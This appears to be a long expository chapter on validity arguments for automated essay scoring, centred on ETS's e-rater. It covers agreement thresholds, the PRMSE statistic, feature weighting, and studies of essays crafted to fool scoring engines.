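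The evaluation inference has failed for this essay, but the evidence for generalization looks as good as ever, because the student uses the same introduction on every prompt and gets the extra half point each time. The university then admits someone who writes less well than the score suggests. Old correlations with outside indicators would not reveal the problem either if the people in those studies had never attended the coaching school. Burstein and LaFlair argue more generally that if a scoring system is biased against some group or does not capture the construct accurately, the argument weakens, however good the evidence for the other inferences is.

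If e-rater scored alone in this example, the student would gain a full point, twice the gain when a human also scores the essay. Evidence for e-rater as a second rater therefore does not justify using it as the only one. The same problem arises when the task changes. In 2023, ETS replaced the Independent task with one that asks test takers to contribute to an academic discussion. Evidence about opinion essays can support scoring the new task with e-rater only to the extent that both tasks require the same skills and e-rater scores them equally well.

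### Arguments for newer AI systems

A writing teacher would recognise the names of e-rater's features. Many newer engines are harder to fit into a validity argument because nobody can easily say what determines their scores. Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), in *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores*, argue that engines should be transparent and relevant to the construct "as much as is currently feasible". They concede that many engines cannot reach high accuracy without some features that are difficult to explain and have no obvious link to the construct.

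Adding an obscure feature may improve agreement with human raters, which strengthens the backing for the evaluation inference, but it also makes the explanation inference harder to defend. Ferrara and Qunbar draw on ideas from AI ethics, such as an examinee's right to an explanation of a score. A student who asks why an essay got a 2 learns little from being told that its features resembled those of other essays with a 2. But "currently feasible" is a generous standard, because if the most accurate engine available is completely opaque, a testing program could say that it has been as transparent as feasible. A better question is whether a more transparent engine would be accurate enough for the intended use.

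Burstein and LaFlair, who work for Duolingo, try to combine validity arguments with the wider principles of *responsible AI*. They start from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its four functions are, roughly, assigning responsibility for risks (govern), identifying them (map), measuring them (measure) and acting on them (manage). Duolingo's standards apply these functions to the Duolingo English Test. Under validity and reliability, for example, the company aligns its tasks with the language skills it wants to test (map), evaluates its scoring for accuracy and fairness (measure), and identifies methods that give valid and reliable scores (manage).

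Each activity then supports one or more of Chapelle's six inferences. Having people review test questions written by a language model supports the explanation inference, because they check that the content is relevant to the construct. Comparing machine scores with human ones supports evaluation. Having human proctors check a program's suspicions of cheating supports utilization, because a score means little if someone else wrote the essay. Burstein and LaFlair call damage to any of these inferences a *direct harm*. They use *indirect harm* for effects that don't change what scores mean, such as the energy use of large models or the loss of rating jobs.

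The framework is useful for assigning work, and it includes some matters, such as security, that studies of scoring accuracy ignore. It is less useful for deciding whether the work has succeeded. In their history of the field, Burstein and LaFlair credit Ellis Page's 1960s program with addressing domain definition because Page identified essay writing as the construct, even though his early method relied on the fourth root of the number of words. Naming the construct does not show that a task or a score represents it. Burstein and LaFlair are stricter about Shermis and Hamner's 2012 comparison of scoring engines, which they place under evaluation alone, noting that it did not consider construct validity or generalizability.

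### Objections to the argument-based approach

Critics of Kane's approach point out that it has no rule for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Two experts can read the same evidence on a scoring engine, agree on every number, and still disagree about whether the testing program should use the engine. Kane replies that the amount of evidence should depend on the claims. An engine that gives students private feedback on their drafts needs much less support than one that helps decide who gets into university. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement, which is about a single engine and a single use.

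Some testing programs now publish their judgement of each claim. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* describes a "validity scorecard" that Steve Ferrara and colleagues at the testing organisation Cognia developed to summarise the evidence and rate how well it supports the intended interpretations and uses. Readers can see which claims have weak support, although the organisation that fills in the scorecard may also be responsible for the test. When a claim lacks support, the Center advises test developers and users to look quickly for ways to improve the system and to start over only in rare cases.

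The more serious objection is that developers can choose what to put in the argument. They may collect a lot of evidence of agreement, never look for essays that get undeserved scores, and leave out any inference that would be hard to support. The argument can still look rigorous because it cites a study for every assumption it states.

Kane accepted that developers tend to look for confirmation, and thought this was reasonable while they were still building a test and fixing its faults. Once they propose to use it, he wanted a more critical evaluation that tests the most questionable assumptions, preferably carried out by people at some distance from the project. He would also count the omission of a necessary inference as a defect in the argument. ETS took a similarly critical approach when it challenged people to trick an early version of e-rater. Burstein and LaFlair report that irrelevant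 characteristics, such as length gained through repetition, were shown to affect the scores in some cases.

Kane's reply describes what a conscientious developer would do, but less conscientious developers may not do it. Outside review is the obvious safeguard, and Elliot and colleagues quote Kane's maxim that "public claims require public justification", but companies often keep their scoring methods secret. NCME says the 2014 revision of the *Standards* identified a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. A later guide to validity arguments for automated scoring, by David Dorsey, Hillary Michaels and Ferrara, discusses audits and external evaluations. HumRRO, the research organisation that announced the guide, lists these among the continuing challenges. An auditor can do a fair amount without seeing the code. For example, anyone who can submit essays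 and receive scores can check whether a memorised introduction earns extra points. But finding a weakness that nobody has thought of is much harder without knowing which features the engine uses.

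## What does ETS guidance ask for, and how are its thresholds set?

Kane's approach has no rule for when the evidence is sufficient, but a testing program that has built a scoring engine still has to decide whether to use it. ETS researchers have proposed numerical thresholds to help with that decision, and the best-known ones date from 2012. ETS has since moved towards setting thresholds test by test, and it accepts less agreement with human raters when there is more evidence of other kinds.

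### The 2012 thresholds

Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, ask for five kinds of evidence:

- The engine's abilities fit the purpose of the test.
- Its scores agree with human scores.
- Its scores relate to independent measures.
- Its scores generalise across tasks and versions of the test.
- Its use has acceptable consequences for test takers as a whole and for subgroups.

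How well scores generalise depends partly on how developers build the scoring model. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts AES NLP*, tried a separate model for each essay prompt, one generic model for all prompts, and a generic model with a separate constant for each prompt. A generic model can score a new prompt without new human ratings, but it may give scores that are too high on some prompts, which the constant can correct.

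Williamson and colleagues gave specific guidelines only for high-stakes tests on which the engine complements human raters. According to Casabianca and colleagues, three of their criteria have come into wide use:

- The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- It is less than 0.10 below the same statistic for two human raters. Researchers call this loss *degradation*.
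- The standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores is less than 0.15.

The usual reason for the 0.70 threshold is that two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 share about half their variance, since the shared proportion is the square of the correlation. It is less clear why half should be enough.

The limit on degradation can also fail a machine that agrees better with human raters than one that passes. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.80 on one prompt, and the machine's scores correlate with theirs at 0.71. The loss is 0.09, so the machine passes. On another prompt, the raters correlate at 0.85 and the machine correlates with them at 0.74. The loss is 0.11, so this machine fails despite its higher correlation with the raters.

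### Do, document, evaluate

The ETS guidance, issued in 2021 and published as a research report in 2022, treats agreement as one part of a longer process called "do-document-evaluate". A testing program carries out a procedure that should lead to valid scores, documents it, and evaluates whether it worked. The program does this for the task, the environment in which people answer it, the rating, and the calculation of the reported score.

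The ETS guidance addresses the quality of human ratings before it turns to the scoring engine. In its hypothetical admissions test, experts have already scored about one in 20 of the responses a rater sees. Once a year, raters also rescore essays by 2,000 earlier test takers without knowing which essays are old. If essays that originally got a 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75, the program investigates whether its raters' standards have drifted.

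ETS also lists what developers should record about the engine itself.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before building | How the features relate to the construct, how good the human ratings are, and whether the sample of essays represents the people who take the test |
| While building | The statistical methods that developers tried, the reasons for their choice, the weight of each feature, and the rules for detecting atypical responses |
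| After building | The accuracy of the scores, the situations in which nobody should use the model, and the results of continuing checks |

Developers have to measure accuracy on essays they did not use to build the model. They should do this for individual tasks, section scores and, where possible, total scores. A total can hide a bad task score because the other tasks dilute it, but that score may still measure the wrong thing. ETS prefers models that people can explain, unless a more complex one is substantially more accurate.

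These records let someone else check the work, but a program can keep flawless records of a weak study. ETS says its practices depend on professional judgement and are not simply a checklist.

### Allowing for errors in human ratings

The 2012 thresholds apply to agreement between machine scores and human ratings, which contain errors of their own, so measured agreement depends partly on the quality of the raters. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 raters of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. Scores from one of the better systems correlated 0.69 on average with the mean rating of two raters who agreed poorly, and the same scores correlated 0.86 with the mean rating of two raters who agreed well.

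Degradation did not solve the problem. For this one system, it ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. A negative value means the machine agreed with human raters better than they agreed with each other. When the researchers checked different systems against different raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on degradation.

ETS therefore recommends comparing the machine with the human true score. Nobody can observe that score, but two ratings of the same essays are enough to estimate how closely the machine predicts it. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the two ratings of an essay and $T$ its true score:

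$$H_1 = T + e_1, \qquad H_2 = T + e_2$$

The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have an average of zero and the same variance, $\sigma^2$. They are unrelated to each other, to the true score and to the machine score $M$. The two ratings then have only $T$ in common, so their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ and their correlation is the reliability of a single rating:

$$\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

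The machine's covariance with a rating is the same as its covariance with the true score, because the rater's error is unrelated to $M$. Its correlation with the rating is lower, though, because the error makes the ratings more spread out:

$$\mathrm{Cor}(M,H) = \mathrm{Cor}(M,T)\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(T)}{\mathrm{SD}(H)} = \mathrm{Cor}(M,T)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}$$

Dividing by the square root gives the *disattenuated correlation*, an estimate of how closely the machine scores follow the true scores:

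$$\mathrm{Cor}(M,T) = \frac{\mathrm{Cor}(M,H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Cor}(H_1,H_2)}}$$

If two raters correlate 0.70 and the machine correlates 0.72 with a rater, the disattenuated correlation is 0.72/√0.70, or 0.86. Its square is 0.74, so the machine scores account for about 74% of the variance in true scores.

A correlation ignores scores that are all too high or too spread out. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) takes these faults into account. Someone who knew nothing about an essay could do no better than guess the average true score, and the mean squared error of that guess is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. PRMSE is the share of this error that the machine removes:

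$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine is no better than the guess. To estimate it, developers take the mean squared difference between machine scores and human ratings and subtract $\sigma^2$, the part that comes from the raters. They can estimate $\sigma^2$ as half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same essay, because that difference consists only of two independent rating errors.

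With $r$ for the disattenuated correlation and $\mu$ for an average, the formula for PRMSE becomes

$$\mathrm{PRMSE} = r^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_M-\mu_T}{\mathrm{SD}(T)}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mathrm{SD}(M)}{\mathrm{SD}(T)} - r\right)^2$$

The squared correlation is the highest PRMSE the machine can achieve. The other two terms are penalties for a wrong average and a wrong spread. In the example, PRMSE is 0.74 if both are ideal. If the machine scores are too high on average by 0.2 standard deviations of the true scores, PRMSE falls by 0.04 to 0.70.

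The ideal spread is $r$ times that of the true scores, so a less accurate machine should keep its scores closer to the average. Many developers instead stretch the machine scores until they vary as much as the human ratings, which gives the highest possible QWK. In the example, with no shift in the average, this moves the two statistics in opposite directions:

| Spread of the machine scores | QWK | PRMSE |
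|---|---|---|
| Ideal for PRMSE | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Same as the human ratings | 0.72 | 0.63 |

With a threshold of 0.70 for both statistics, the engine passes only on PRMSE before stretching and only on QWK afterwards.

In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for the system whose correlations had varied so much, close to the correct value of 0.80. They recommend estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 responses and poor raters, some estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible because a share of the error cannot exceed 1.

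The method also requires that raters receive responses at random and that rating errors be no larger for some essays than for others. The second condition may well fail in practice, since an unusual essay is probably harder to rate than an ordinary one. Loukina and colleagues leave the effect of unequal errors to future research.

Even if every assumption holds, PRMSE does not show what kind of errors the machine makes. Machine A makes random errors and machine B rewards long words, but both have an error variance of 0.25 against a true-score variance of 1, so both have a PRMSE of 0.75.

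### Testing PRMSE on an English test

PRMSE had no accepted threshold when ETS researchers began to use it. To find out what different values mean for test takers, Casabianca and colleagues used data from 11,532 schoolchildren who took an English test. They picked one writing question, which asked students to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. The engine scored it very accurately, with a PRMSE of 0.986.

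The researchers then deliberately distorted the machine scores by adding random error, shifting the average or changing the spread. After each change, they recalculated the students' written language scores, which combine reading and writing. They did this for the full 32-question test and for two shorter versions, the shortest with 16 questions. The picture question was worth 4.65% of the points on the full test and 8.70% on the shortest.

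The table compares some of the results with those from human ratings of the same question. "Typical difference" is the root mean squared difference in students' final scores. Those scores had a standard deviation of about 60 on the full test and 65 to 72 on the shortest. The last column shows the share of students who stayed at the same performance level, out of four.

| Change to the machine scores | PRMSE | QWK | Typical difference, full test | Typical difference, shortest test | Same level, shortest test |
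|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 98.8% |
| Some random error | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 97.6% |
| More random error | 0.70 | 0.74 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 96.7% |
| Most random error | 0.46 | 0.57 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 90.0% |
| Large shift in the average | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 92.2% |
| Much wider spread | 0.68 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 98.7% |

Casabianca and colleagues conclude that scores with a PRMSE below 0.70 can change results noticeably, and that 0.70 might serve as a minimum unless there is additional evidence for the scores. They chose that cutoff in advance because it was already customary for QWK. Their results don't change suddenly at 0.70. On the full test, most of the damage from random error has already happened by the time PRMSE falls to 0.70. On the shortest test, random error produces a typical difference of 14.2 points at 0.70 and of 15.2 to 16.7 points below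 it.

Changes to scores that produce similar PRMSE values can also have quite different effects on students' performance levels. Shifting the average gave a PRMSE of 0.66, and widening the spread gave 0.68. But on the shortest test, the shift put about 900 students in a different level than human ratings would have, while the wider spread did so for about 150. A program that reports performance levels therefore has to check them as well as PRMSE.

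The study better supports stricter thresholds on short tests. On a test with 16 questions, the researchers saw a notable effect at a PRMSE of around 0.90. They add that several machine-scored questions on a long test could have the same effect as one on a short test, so each might need a higher PRMSE. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* similarly warns that the usual agreement thresholds for human raters may allow too much inaccuracy as the number of constructed-response items increases.

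Adding random error to a single question is a fairly mild test, though. If the engine scored all six writing questions and had a bias like machine B's, the same students would gain on every question.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention, without explanation, another item with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. These numbers can't all come from the same scores, because with averages this close, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. Rounding is one possible explanation. Suppose half of all answers to a question deserve a 1 and half deserve a 0, and an engine gives 0.6 to the good answers and 0.4 to the bad ones. Rounding turns these into perfect scores with a QWK of 1. The unrounded scores are each wrong by 0.4, so their mean squared error is 0.16. The variance of the true scores is 0.25, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. ETS advises developers to use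 rounded scores when they study the effect on test results, if the test itself uses rounded scores.

### How much agreement is enough?

ETS has no single threshold for all tests. It asks developers to consider three questions:

1. How much does the case for the scores depend on agreement with human raters? It depends less on agreement if research links the features to the construct, if people can see how the model weighs them, or if the scores relate as expected to measures other than the ratings. An opaque model provides less evidence of this kind, so it needs more agreement.
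2. How does the program use the machine scores? If they replace human ratings and nothing else changes, they have to be very close to those ratings. The program can accept a looser match if it calculates all results from machine scores and multiple-choice answers, and has enough other evidence about what the machine scores mean.
3. How much harm could the machine's errors do? The threshold should rise with the stakes of the test and with the machine score's share of the result.

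An engine used only to check human raters also needs strong agreement with them, even though its scores never count. A poor engine would miss bad ratings and send good ones back for another rating, which costs money without improving the scores.

ETS uses the answers to set a threshold between 0.70 and 0.95. Above 0.95, it considers machine scores interchangeable with human ratings for most purposes. The two will have a similar average and spread and similar correlations with other measures, with little room for construct-irrelevant variance. A single human rating falls well short of 0.95. Its squared correlation with the true score equals the correlation between two raters, which Bennett and Zhang reported as 0.74 and 0.78 for the GRE's two essay tasks.

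The double standard is reasonable because an engine can make the same mistake for the same kind of writer every time. Even a PRMSE of 0.95 does not rule this out. Suppose machine B rewarded long words so slightly that its PRMSE was exactly 0.95. The reward would then have a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. A writer who memorised enough long words to raise their use by two standard deviations would gain about 0.45 standard deviations of true scores, which would lift an average writer above 67% of the group. PRMSE describes only the essays in the sample, and few of those writers may have tried this.

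ETS gives two reasons for setting the minimum squared disattenuated correlation at 0.70. First, programs often require a reliability of at least 0.70 from human raters, so this minimum holds the machine to the same standard. The second reason is experience with the 2012 thresholds, which required 0.70 both between two raters and between machine and rater. If both values are exactly 0.70, the squared disattenuated correlation is 0.70²/0.70 = 0.70.

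The old and new minimums sometimes give different results. The machine that correlated 0.71 with raters who correlated 0.80 met the 2012 thresholds for agreement, but its squared disattenuated correlation is only 0.63. If the raters correlate only 0.40 with each other, a machine can reach 0.70 on the new measure with a correlation of just 0.53 with their ratings. ETS sets no minimum for human reliability, although it says a value of about 0.30 or less casts doubt on whether the raters can use the rubric. In ETS's own work, the models have nearly always been too inaccurate when the QWK between two raters was below 0.60.

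ETS would allow values below 0.70 in special cases, mainly where the stakes are low, the question counts for little and human ratings are not central to what the scores mean.

### Two invented tests

The guidance applies the three questions to two fictitious tests, a writing test for admission to professional schools and a social studies test that gives teachers feedback during the school year.

| | Admissions test | Social studies test |
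|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | Well-researched features, a transparent model and years of use | Mostly sequences of letters and words, a complex model and little experience |
| Use of machine scores | Averaged with a human rating | The only scores for written answers |
| Possible harm | High stakes and only two essays | Low stakes, with written answers worth 40% of the total |
| Threshold | PRMSE of 0.75 | Squared disattenuated correlation of 0.80 |

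The statistics differ because the average and spread of the machine scores matter when a program averages those scores with human ratings on a fixed scale. In the social studies test, a later step puts the total scores on a common scale anyway.

The low-stakes social studies test has the higher threshold because its program has little evidence besides agreement. The admissions program also has research on its features and a model whose weights match expert opinion. ETS says it might have asked for 0.90 or even 0.95 if the social studies test had high stakes and either fewer questions or more weight on the written answers.

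This trade-off makes sense, but some of the other evidence in the example is weaker than it looks. ETS counts it in the admissions engine's favour that it has been used for several years without any sign of problems. That is reassuring only if someone was looking for problems, and the existing engine's PRMSE of 0.66, below the general minimum of 0.75, suggests that there was one. The proposed upgrade raises the PRMSE to 0.76, but a margin of 0.01 could be due to chance, which is one reason ETS advises developers to consider confidence intervals.

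The social studies results show what the threshold does in practice.

| Prompt | QWK, two humans | QWK, machine and human | Squared disattenuated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On prompts 2 to 5, the machine agrees with human raters better than the raters agree with each other, so a testing program that required only this would accept four of the five prompts. Only prompt 5 reaches 0.80, and ETS's rule is to set the others aside for further analysis. But the summary of the same evaluation reports no major concerns about prompts 2 and 3, even though both are also below 0.70. The guidance gives two interpretations of its own invented results, so real testing programs will probably interpret theirs in different ways too.

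### What the guidance leaves open

ETS describes its thresholds as checkpoints in a larger decision rather than a pass mark. It does not rank the three questions or give a formula for turning the answers into a number. The two examples do not show why the thresholds should be 0.75 and 0.80 rather than, say, 0.80 and 0.85. ETS accepts that expert judgement will almost certainly play a part.

Under the guidance, developers should write down their answers and their reasons for the threshold, and everyone with an interest in the scores should agree on the number before the evaluation. Otherwise, a company that has already paid for an engine might see a result of 0.72 and then decide that 0.72 is enough. But the guidance also allows clients to set thresholds, and cost can influence the choice between human and machine scoring as long as the program records how it did.

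It is also unclear how far a given piece of other evidence should lower the required agreement. Research on the features can show that an engine measures some aspects of good writing, but it does not identify what makes up the part of the true score that the engine fails to predict, which might be the quality of the argument. A lower threshold is easier to justify if the other evidence addresses the likely errors, for instance by showing that the machine does not give writers with weak arguments higher scores than people do.

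The guidance covers only engines trained to predict human ratings. ETS explains that it used no other kind at the time and so had no other practices to describe. It also left for later any tasks designed from the start for machine scoring, without reference to human ratings. For example, an engine might use rules written by experts to award points for each correct step in a mathematical solution. Developers could still calculate its PRMSE against human ratings, but they could not tell from a low value whether the engine or the raters had departed from the rules.

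ETS researchers Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) have since discussed the evidence for scores from generative AI in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

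## Does the machine respond to the quality being tested?

An engine can pass every threshold for agreement with human raters even if its developers know little about what raises an essay's score. ETS therefore also wants evidence about the features the engine uses to score essays. A feature is *construct-relevant* if it measures part of the construct (the quality being tested), such as control of grammar. Having relevant features is not enough, because the set may leave out something important, or the weights may make a minor skill count for most of the score.

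### What e-rater measures

The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein described in 2006 has ten features.

| Feature | What e-rater calculates |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults of each type, relative to the number of words |
| Organization | How much of a five-paragraph plan is there: an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion |
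| Development | The average length of these parts |
| Vocabulary | How common or rare the words are |
| Word length | The average number of characters per word |
| Topical vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of the best essays |

E-rater finds many errors by looking for unusual combinations of words. Its developers trained it on a large collection of edited text, in which it counted pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech. If a pair in a student's essay is much rarer in that collection than expected, e-rater treats it as a possible error.

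Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features fairly independent of essay length, but the error rates still contain a small bonus for it. Many essays have no errors of a given type, which gives the raw rates an awkward distribution. E-rater therefore adds 1 to each count before it calculates the rate and takes the logarithm:

$$\log\left(\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{words}}\right)$$

If neither essay contains an error, one of 100 words gets log(1/100) and one of 400 words gets log(1/400). The longer essay therefore appears to have a lower error rate, although both are free of mistakes.

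For topical vocabulary, e-rater turns each essay into a list of word weights. The weight of word $i$ is

$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{F_{\max}} \times \log\left(\frac{N}{N_i}\right)$$

where $F_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, $F_{\max}$ is the count for the essay's most frequent word, $N$ is the number of training essays, and $N_i$ is the number of those that contain the word. A word counts for more if the writer uses it often and few other writers use it at all. E-rater then compares the list with a similar one for each score level. This comparison ignores word order, so "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" look the same. Both sentences are grammatical too, and the other features do not distinguish them either.

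None of e-rater's ten features measures whether a statement is true or whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. Ellis Page called the intrinsic qualities of writing *trins* and the measurable quantities that stand in for them *proxes*. His original program used about 30 proxes, including average sentence length and the number of paragraphs. Among e-rater's proxes, a count of grammatical errors is a fairly direct measure of grammatical accuracy, but average word length is a much less direct measure of good word choice.

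### Why the best-predicting weights can look wrong

When two features are correlated, regression can give nearly all the weight to the one that better predicts human ratings, regardless of how much a writing teacher would value it.

Suppose an engine has only two features, organization and essay length, both standardised. Organization correlates 0.50 with the human ratings, length correlates 0.65 with them, and the two features correlate 0.70 with each other. The regression weight for organization is

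$$b_{\text{org}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.65 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} = 0.09$$

The same formula with the two features swapped gives length a weight of 0.59, or 87% of the total. If length correlated 0.75 with the ratings instead, the weight for organization would be −0.05, and a better-organized essay would get a lower score than a less organized one of the same length. The calculation is correct in both cases. Organization adds little to the prediction once length is known, even if it is what teachers care about.

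The developers could ignore the regression and weight both features equally. In the first version of the example, the scores' correlation with human ratings would fall only from 0.65 to 0.62, while their correlation with essay length would fall from almost 1 to 0.92.

Attali and Burstein found that real engines have similar freedom in how they weight essay features. Across more than 25,000 essays on 64 prompts from ten programs, covering grades six to twelve, the GMAT and the TOEFL, scores from a single fixed set of weights agreed with human raters about as well as scores from a separate regression for every prompt. For sixth-grade essays, kappa was 0.33 with the fixed weights and 0.31 with the separate regressions. But when they ran one regression per program, some of the weights varied a lot. The weight for similarity to the best essays had a standard deviation across programs almost as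 large as its average, so what counted as good writing depended partly on the test.

If very different weights produce about the same agreement, agreement can't show which weights are right. Developers can therefore choose defensible weights with little loss of accuracy.

### When writing experts set the weights

In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) asked writing experts to make that choice. The essays came from a 2002 online trial of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. In the trial, 1,255 eighth-graders each wrote one informative and one persuasive essay. The researchers used a slightly older version of e-rater with 12 features, including the total number of words.

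Two committees, each with five teachers, state education officials and academics, divided 100 points among five dimensions of writing. They did this first without knowing how e-rater measured the dimensions. They then learned about the features and revised their weights. Committee 1 also saw e-rater's usual weights before its final decision, while committee 2 did not. These are the average weights for the informative essay, in percent:

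| Dimension | Committee 1, first and final | Committee 2, first and final | E-rater's usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13, then 25 | 16, then 23 | 43 |
| Organization and development | 37, then 24 | 36, then 29 | 14 |
| Topical vocabulary | 28, then 19 | 35, then 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11, then 13 | 9, then 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11, then 19 | 4, then 2 | 30 |

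E-rater's usual weights came from regression, except the weight for length. ETS set that one by hand, at a default of 30%, to keep length from counting too much.

The committees' first weights differed from each other by only 3 or 4 points on average, but from e-rater's by 17 to 21. Individual experts agreed much less than the committees did, and in committee 2 their final weights for organization and development ranged from 0 to 50. Ten people are too few to show what writing experts in general would choose.

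Ben-Simon and Bennett then scored about 1,000 new responses to each prompt. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the informative essay and the second is for the persuasive one. The machine scores are compared with the average of two human ratings, and the human rater's scores with a second rater's.

| Source of the score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with essay length |
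|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.78, 0.87 | 0.57, 0.66 |
| E-rater, usual weights | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| E-rater, committee 1 | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| E-rater, committee 2 | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.76 |

Committee 1 reduced the weight of length from 30% to 19%, yet its scores followed length more closely than before. It had also given more weight to organization and development, which this version of e-rater measured by the number of parts in the essay and their average length. Multiplying those two numbers gives the total length of the parts, so the added weight indirectly rewarded length.

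Committee 2 gave length almost no weight, but its scores still correlated more strongly with length than the human ratings did. Random errors in the ratings explain only part of the difference. Correcting for them raises the human ratings' correlations with length to about 0.65 and 0.71, still lower than those of any version of e-rater.

The weights from committee 2 did not clearly produce more valid scores either. For 687 of the students, Ben-Simon and Bennett had results from two other NAEP essays, scored by other raters. E-rater's scores had correlations of 0.49 and 0.53 with these results when it used its usual weights, and 0.44 and 0.52 when it used committee 2's.

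The experts often rejected the scores that their own weights produced. For each prompt, the researchers picked 60 responses on which a committee's version of e-rater differed from the human rater by at least two points. Committee members saw both scores without labels and chose the better one or gave their own. Committee 2's judgements correlated 0.80 and 0.86 with the human scores, but only 0.28 and 0.36 with the scores from its own weights. These responses exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose them for their large disagreements. About 70% or more of the reasons the experts gave for their judgements concerned content and organization. In some cases, e-rater had given a higher score than the human to a response that merely restated the prompt.

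The experts had set weights for qualities that e-rater measured only crudely, and no choice of weights could add a quality that its features left out. They objected that e-rater recognised no plan other than the five-paragraph essay, that harder words are not always better, and that it did not detect figurative language or a personal voice. Some gave extra weight to the features they disliked least, just to reduce the influence of the others.

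Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that experts start from the regression weights and adjust them moderately. This would be easy and would keep agreement with human raters high. But committee 1 did roughly that, and its scores were the most closely related to essay length.

### Equal weights and the problem of length

Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, tried the simpler solution of giving every feature the same weight. He used essays by people who had taken the TOEFL twice within a short time to check how consistent their scores were. The equal-weights scores were as reliable as those from regression and correlated significantly less with essay length. They also better fitted the three groups of features that a factor analysis had found, which were word use, grammar and discourse.

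Equal weights are easy to explain, but they depend on how the developers happened to divide the features. Grammar, usage, mechanics and style are four of the ten features in the 2006 version, so together they would get 40% of the weight. If the developers had combined them into a single error rate, that rate would get one seventh.

It is also debatable how far a score should follow length. A longer essay often has more examples and better-developed ideas, which is one reason human ratings correlate with length too. But typing speed and repetition also affect length. Attali and Burstein accept that a program that only counted words could agree with raters almost as well as another rater does, and that it would clearly not be valid. Perelman's case against automated scoring in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* also centres on length.

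### Adding up points and applying rules

Even with better features and weights, e-rater would combine the features differently from a human rater. In 2018, Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson of ETS published a study of GRE essays from groups whose average e-rater and human scores differed noticeably. They used statistical analysis and human review to look for the cause. The human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features.

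In Texas, an essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a writer can make up for a missing argument with correct grammar and a wide vocabulary. The two methods give very different results for a fluent essay with no ideas or one on the wrong topic. Neither method is automatically right, and Ramineni and Williamson considered that the human scoring might also be at fault.

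### Essays written to fool the engine

An *atypical response* is one unlike those the engine was built for, such as an off-topic, copied or nonsensical essay. Ordinary samples contain few of these, so researchers usually have to create them to test how an engine scores such essays.

In an ETS study published in 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues explained to writing experts how the e-rater scoring engine worked and invited them to write GRE essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained raters also scored each essay, and the researchers measured the experts' success by the gap between the raters' scores and e-rater's. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One successful method was repetition, which made the essay longer without adding any errors. ETS responded by changing the engine. Later versions flag such essays, according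 to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in *Stumping e-rater*. In 2006, Attali and Burstein still knew of no other published study that had tested the problem directly, and they called for more.

In 2014 Perelman went further and, with students from MIT and Harvard, built BABEL, a program that produces a whole essay from a few key words. Its sentences are mostly grammatical and full of rare words, but they mean nothing. He submitted such essays to online practice versions of commercial engines and got high scores. The essays had the length, syntax and vocabulary of good writing but no thought behind them, so they matched its proxes without its trins. Four years later, Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor described a detector for BABEL essays that they had developed for e-rater. Such a detector can catch essays from a known generator, but it may not recognise nonsense from a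 different one.

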